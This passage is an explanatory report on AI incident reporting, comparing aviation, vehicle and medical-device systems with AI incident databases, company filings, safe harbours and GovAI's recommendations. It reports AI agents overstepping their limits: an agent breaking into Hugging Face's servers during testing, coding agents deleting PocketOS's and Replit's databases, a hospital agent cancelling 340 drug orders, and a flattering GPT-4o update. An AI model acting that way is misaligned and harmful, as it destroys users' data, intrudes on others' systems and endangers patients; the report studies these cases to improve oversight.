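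Even with a mature incident-reporting system, a fault can be corrected too slowly. On 28 October 2018, a bad sensor reading caused flight-control software to push down the nose of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia. The crew regained control, but their log entry left out important details, including how they had regained it. The next morning, the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure while engineers worked on the software. Less than five months after the first crash, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet.

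After the first crash, it was a mistake to keep the aircraft flying on the assumption that people would catch the fault within seconds. The software wasn't AI, but a developer that restarts an agent with a warning to its users is making much the same assumption.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

These systems depend on conditions that general-purpose AI often doesn't meet.

| Condition | Vehicles | Medical devices | Aircraft | General-purpose AI |
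|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known operator | Yes | Usually | Yes | Often unknown to the victim |
| Countable use | Miles | Patients, though reports omit the total | Flights or hours | No agreed unit |
| Physical event | A crash | Clear for hardware, less so for predictions | A crash or close call | Uncommon |
| Regulator able to order a correction | NHTSA | FDA | FAA | Rarely |

NHTSA's rule that an allegation starts the reporting deadline would be useful for AI, but only when people can tell which company's system was involved. A robotaxi can be identified by its number plate and logo. When Hugging Face announced in July that an unknown agent had broken into its servers, no developer would have had notice of an allegation about its own system, so the deadline would not have started. The rule would work better for deployed products such as coding assistants, because customers know which company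 is responsible for them.

Exposure is harder to count for AI because its uses differ so much. One request may produce a sentence, while another starts an agent that works for a week. Developers could still count narrower activities, such as sessions in which an agent has permission to delete live data. If one agent destroyed 2 databases in 10,000 such sessions and another destroyed 3 in a million, the second would have more incidents but a far lower incident rate. Developers already hold most of these numbers, so a regulator could request them along with incident reports, although NHTSA chose not to request mileage.

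Even without a physical event, a deleted database or a login to somebody else's server is as easy to date and verify as a dented bumper. Wrong advice is harder to date and verify, like a missed stroke diagnosis, so incident reports cannot replace measured error rates for such errors.

Correction is in some ways easier for AI than for aircraft. A developer that hosts its own model controls every copy, much as Waymo controls its fleet, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in about a day. But nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. Regulators can also order corrections only in some cases. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, points out that NHTSA and the FDA can already recall unsafe products that contain AI. But no US agency had clear authority to order a correction after a coding agent wiped PocketOS's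 database. The EU is an exception because it can order a general-purpose model off the market, though this power is so far untested. A regulator with such powers should also ask for evidence that a fix works, as California has now done.

Aviation's split between mandatory and voluntary reporting suits AI well. Gailmard and colleagues recommend mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary ones for the rest, which is roughly how US aviation treats accidents and close calls. Several proposals would also copy aviation's leniency towards people who report, but this is harder to adapt to AI, because an AI engineer has no pilot's licence to protect and may be more afraid of an employer or a lawsuit.

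Independent investigation would also be useful, although AI failures are difficult to investigate. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) lists three reasons: failures depend heavily on the setting, their causes can arise at many points in a system's life, and the visible behaviour often doesn't reveal the cause. However, investigators can rerun a saved model, but not a crashed aircraft's flight. A duty like aviation's to preserve the wreckage would therefore have to cover the model itself.

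## Learning from incidents across organisations

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found similar intrusions it had missed. Lessons don't always spread this well. An AI agent deleted PocketOS's database nine months after Replit's agent had done much the same in a widely reported case. The founder of the AI Incident Database argues that companies keep repeating such mistakes because there is no collective memory of AI failures.

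### Three public collections

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and editors check each one against the database's rules. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, counted 1,597 incidents in a copy of the database from 27 July 2026. The database's own numbering had reached 1,697 by 19 September.

The OECD's monitor relies on software. According to the OECD, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day picks out events that involve AI. Language models classify these events, and another model checks whether each one should be merged with the most similar existing entries. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, so later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. The Medicare breach could easily appear several times, because the news came out in stages between September and November.

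On 5 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, some of which involved no malfunction of an AI system. For example, two of the latest entries were about the same fall in the price of bitcoin, after investors sold it for fear that AI would help break its encryption. The monitor had also logged warnings about AI from Bill Gates and the head of Britain's MI6 as hazards.

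According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, MIT's tracker takes about 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label them by cause, harm and severity. Adding its total to the database's would therefore count the same incidents twice.

The tracker's labels are still uncertain. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) describes a pilot in which two experts independently labelled ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Several models agreed at least that well with the labels the experts later settled on, but that is a low standard. On the EU's risk categories, four of the eight models did worse than chance. Clearer instructions fixed this for the best model, though the team wrote and tested them on the same ten incidents. The team plans a larger study.

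| Collection | How cases get in | Latest known size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit reports and editors review them | 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026 | Favours prominent cases in English-language media |
| OECD monitor | Software selects events from the news | About 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026 | Includes duplicates and general warnings |
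| MIT tracker | Copies the AI Incident Database | About 1,600 incidents | Has the database's gaps, plus labelling errors |

### Why the count is rising

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, puts the AI Incident Database's total for 2025 at 362 incidents, up from 233 in 2024. This 55% rise doesn't show that AI systems have become less reliable. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, incidents per use fell by about 22%. Nobody has a good measure of total use, so the true rate is unknown.

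The press may also have become more interested in AI. The OECD says that coverage of incidents and hazards has grown but has fallen as a share of all AI news. This suggests that the growth of AI news explains much of the increase. However, the share would also fall if failures became more common but coverage of AI companies' finances grew even faster.

Stanford and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders directly about AI incidents rather than relying on press reports. Stanford HAI reports that 8% of organisations said they had had AI incidents in 2024, and the same share in 2025. Among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These organisations may have had more failures or become better at noticing them.

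Much of the public record covers incidents other than malfunctions. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* labels 51% of incidents as intentional, which would include deepfake scams. The share it attributes to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, but the number of such failures may still have grown because total incidents rose. For example, if the share had dropped from 30% to 25% between 2024 and 2025, the number would have risen from about 70 to about 90. Only 2% of the tracker's incidents happened before deployment, so it offers little evidence about failures in testing, such as the Hugging Face breach.

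Some incidents also enter the database years after they were first reported. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate cameras to follow his estranged wife, which the news had covered in October 2022. Stanford warns that totals for past years keep changing because of such late additions. Since 2024 has had a year longer than 2025 to accumulate them, the 55% rise may even be too low.

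### Estimating what the databases miss

Researchers can estimate how many incidents are missing from two databases by comparing their entries, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose database A holds 300 incidents and database B holds 200, with 60 in common. Together they record 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different incidents.

A contains 60 of B's 200 incidents, or 30%. If B's incidents are typical, A has also found about 30% of all incidents, so the total is about 300 / 0.3 = 1,000. In general,

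total ≈ (incidents in A × incidents in B) / incidents in both

By this estimate, the two databases have missed about 560 incidents.

The calculation assumes that an incident in A is no more likely than any other to be in B. This is false if both databases rely on the same newspapers, because a famous case will probably be in both and an obscure one in neither. The table shows how a much larger total could produce the same figures.

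| | All incidents | In A | In B | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely reported | 100 | 60 | 80 | 48 |
| Barely reported | 2,400 | 240 | 120 | 12 |
| Total | 2,500 | 300 | 200 | 60 |

Within each row, the databases find incidents independently. But most of the overlap comes from the 100 famous cases, which makes A look far more complete than it is, so the formula still gives 1,000 when the true total is 2,500. Incidents that never reach the press would add to that total.

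Poor matching instead inflates the estimate. If researchers recognise only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, perhaps because the databases use different titles, the estimate rises to 1,500. Real AI databases rely on the press, which is probably the bigger problem because whole categories of failure never make the news.

A second source that doesn't depend on the press would help a lot. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that US aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of commercial aircraft collisions with wildlife. One central system supplies most of those reports, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%. AI has nothing similar yet, though insurance claims or hospital records could fill part of the gap.

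### Few incidents appear in company filings

Listed US companies must tell investors about important events, so their filings could be a second source of information about AI incidents. To test this, Chincholikar and Chawla matched 307 of the 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database to 21 listed US companies. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three-quarters of the matches. They then searched the matched company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

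| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The few disclosures mostly followed large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it closed its algorithmic home-buying business, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment for Cruise. No disclosure specifically mentioned any of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors.

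The general language seldom helps investors. Only 84 of the 278 incidents in that group had filings that mentioned both the kind of technology and the kind of harm involved. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of more than 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though the mentions were often generic. A company can therefore discuss AI risk at length without revealing that anything has gone wrong.

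The count of four is fairly reliable but not exact. A second reviewer disagreed with the classification of all three legal cases, and a further check moved one of them into the top row. The researchers also read every relevant filing for 40 incidents with no specific disclosure and found nothing they had missed. Because the sample was small, the search could still have missed about 7% of such cases.

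The low figure doesn't mean that any of the 21 companies broke the law, because companies have to disclose only what would matter to a reasonable investor. The researchers rated 215 of the 307 incidents as limited in severity. A chatbot's embarrassing answer, for example, is unlikely to matter to Alphabet's shareholders. In 22 cases the company only hosted someone else's content or had little connection with the event. The researchers also left out private companies, which then included Anthropic, and anything companies said on their own websites or in calls with investors. Even so, filings are close to useless as a second list for estimating how many incidents are missing.

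### Why organisations stay silent

Liability is the most obvious reason to keep quiet about an incident, since a candid report can become evidence in a lawsuit. Reporting can also damage a company's reputation, because customers will tend to think worse of a company that publishes its failures than of an equally unreliable one that doesn't. A useful report may also reveal trade secrets, such as how a developer trains its models or who its customers are. And a detailed account of how an agent got into a server could help a criminal do the same.

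Reporting an incident takes staff time, and most of the benefit goes to other organisations. Suppose a company's account of a near miss would save 50 other companies an average of $20,000 each, or $1 million in total, but would expose the reporting company to an expected $100,000 in legal costs. The companies as a group would be better off if it reported, but it has a financial reason not to. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found too little reporting by AI developers and users, as these incentives would suggest.

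Companies do have some private channels. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, notes that the agreement's scope is narrow and that it's unclear how the companies use it. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, opened a confidential channel in 2025. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* says it is for reporting malicious acts, such as tampering with a model. Neither channel suits accidental failures well, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's database by mistake.

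### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour limits how authorities or courts can use a candid report against the party that made it. IAPS's 2024 proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, recommends protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI wants governments to pilot the idea. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news page from the software vendor Emergent, the White House's Super Intelligence Force urged US agencies in November 2026 to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents.

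Critics can reasonably object that this would shield negligence. A company could ignore several warnings, let its agent break into a hospital's computer systems, and then file a frank report to escape the consequences. The hospital would bear the loss, and other developers would learn that they face little penalty for carelessness as long as they report it.

One reply is to protect the report but not the facts in it. US aviation works roughly this way, because the regulator can still record a violation it learns about from another source. The hospital's lawyers could demand the developer's logs even though they couldn't use its report. But this works only if the hospital knows it has a claim. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI told it, so a developer should lose the protection if it hasn't notified the affected party.

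The promise could also cover only what happened before the report. Suppose OpenAI had reported its agents' activity on 27 June 2026, when staff traced an alert to them but let the test continue. A safe harbour could have covered what had happened by then but left the company fully liable for keeping the test running over the next two weeks. This would reward early reports without excusing what a company does after it knows of a problem.

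The case for protecting reports is strongest for near misses. Nobody has been harmed, so protection deprives no victim of compensation, and other organisations still get the warning. For incidents with victims, it seems better to reduce the regulator's fines and leave the victims' claims alone. Companies would have less reason to report than under full protection, but this is much fairer to the people who were hurt.

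Companies may still have little incentive to report incidents even when a safe harbour removes one of the deterrents. IAPS suggests adding a kind of bond, in which developers deposit money and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

Nobody has yet shown that legal protection increases reporting of AI incidents, so a pilot is a sensible way to start. A rise in reports wouldn't prove that the protection worked, because failures might have risen too. Officials could instead take incidents that outsiders discovered and check how many the companies had already reported. If outsiders found 20 and the companies had reported 15 of them, companies would be reporting roughly three-quarters of the incidents that outsiders can discover.

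### Separate systems for learning and accountability

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and rail. They described each system by seven choices, from its policy goal to what the recipient does with a report. They found that few systems successfully combine learning with accountability, because the two goals call for opposite choices. Learning depends on people volunteering their mistakes, which they won't do if the agency they report to may fine them.

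Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need a separate system for each goal. The table applies their seven choices to AI. The entries are one reasonable set of options, and the framework doesn't prescribe them.

| Choice | System for learning | System for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Prevent a repeat | Hold someone responsible for harm |
| Who reports, and to whom | Engineers and users, to a body that can't punish them | Companies and victims, to a regulator |
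| Type of incident | Mainly safety | Safety, security and people's rights |
| How far the event went | Hazards and near misses | Actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential | Known to the regulator |
| What happens next | The body shares the lesson | The regulator audits, fines or orders a repair |

Some incidents, such as an agent breaking into a hospital, will belong in both systems. Reporters would quickly lose trust in the learning body if it passed their names to the regulator, so it would need a clear rule in advance on what it must pass on, as NASA has for aviation crimes and accidents.

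Wei and Heim also doubt that independent databases are enough on their own. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, and its entries often lack the details an engineer would need. They contrast this database with a US directory of dam incidents, which draws on federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. Eight of the nine industries have reporting systems, official or otherwise, that go beyond independent databases.

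Reports should come from many kinds of people, because each sees different failures. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. In one emergency department, care providers reported most of the new incidents, but patients and their families found some that the staff had not reported. Explaining the case of the hospital agent that cancelled 340 drug orders would take reports from both a nurse, who would know about the missed doses, and the supplier's engineer, who would know that the lookup tool had returned an empty list.

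### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 brief, by Zaheed Kara, proposes changes to the reporting laws in the EU and US states. It recommends that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator
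5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two recommendations would have made the law cover OpenAI's earlier warnings, which came during training and testing, when nobody outside the company is known to have been harmed. The recommendations on tracing and data would help investigators. When METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, it had to work with incomplete transcripts that OpenAI had selected.

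METR's inquiry was also voluntary and left out how the behaviour had arisen in training. GovAI points out that EU law doesn't require an outside investigation even when a developer reports a serious incident. A legal duty to investigate would help, but someone would have to define "sufficiently serious" and find enough investigators. A government could probably carry out only a handful of full investigations a year, so it should choose incidents that are likely to recur elsewhere, even if they did little damage.

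The seventh recommendation may be the most valuable, because a report can prevent further failures only if someone acts on it. Waymo filed a recall and updated every affected car in June 2026, but by October its cars were again driving into closed freeway lanes. Proper follow-up would require evidence that the repair works and another check after a few months.

Sharing the lesson from an incident takes much less information than investigating it. In the hospital case, the supplier could write: "Our agent received an empty patient list during maintenance and cancelled every order. Check that your lookup tool returns an error when the register is down, and limit how many orders an agent can cancel." This notice wouldn't name the hospital or reveal a trade secret, but a rival supplier could use it to test its own product the same day.

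Official secrecy can prevent organisations from learning from each other's incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), incident reports under New York's RAISE Act will be exempt from the state's public-records law. There are good security reasons to keep the full reports private, but other developers will learn from them only if the state shares a summary.

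Wei and Heim's warning about mixing goals also applies to GovAI's plan. If a developer has to report a near miss to the authority that can order repairs and impose fines, its lawyers will write the report and will probably include as little as the law allows. A safe harbour reduces this problem, but it would be simpler to send reports of near misses to a body with no power to punish, and reports of incidents that caused harm to the regulator.

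### When no developer can see the failure

Most of these proposals assume that a developer has logs of what its model did, which isn't true when people run an open-weight model on their own machines. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting should therefore cover everyone involved in putting a model to use. They also criticise laws such as New York's for using the computing power spent on training to decide which models are covered. A small model can do a lot of damage if it acts by itself and has powerful tools, so Matias and Zhang would base coverage on a model's autonomy, tools and setting instead.

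In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next. The worm is an example of possible misuse, but such models can malfunction just as invisibly.

Suppose 500 clinics each use an open-weight model to summarise 200 patient notes a day, and it leaves out a drug allergy in one summary in 10,000. The error would occur at each clinic about once every 50 days, and staff who noticed it might well dismiss it as a one-off. Across all the clinics, the model would make ten such errors a day. If staff noticed and reported only one in 50, a shared reporting body would still receive about six reports a month, enough to suggest a common fault. The developer might receive none, because the clinics may never have had any contact with the developer.

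The reports would be useful only if they identified the model precisely. Clinics often buy such a model inside another company's software, and that company may have retrained it or changed its instructions. A report should name the software supplier, the model and its version, and any changes made to it. It should also include a digital fingerprint of the model file, so that investigators could check whether two clinics were running identical copies. If the error appeared in only one supplier's version, investigators would look first at that supplier's changes.

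Warning the clinics is harder than finding the pattern. The developer can publish a corrected model but may not know who is still using the old one. The software supplier has a customer list, so it is usually best placed to send the warning. The website that hosts the model could also put a notice on the download page and alert registered users. Neither the supplier nor the website would reach someone who got a copy from a friend.

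Reporting has to be easy for this to work, because a clinic has no safety team and little to gain from filling in a long form. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier and common standards for incident reports. The simplest version for clinics would be a button in the software that sends the faulty summary and the model's details to the supplier and the reporting body, after staff have removed the patient's name.
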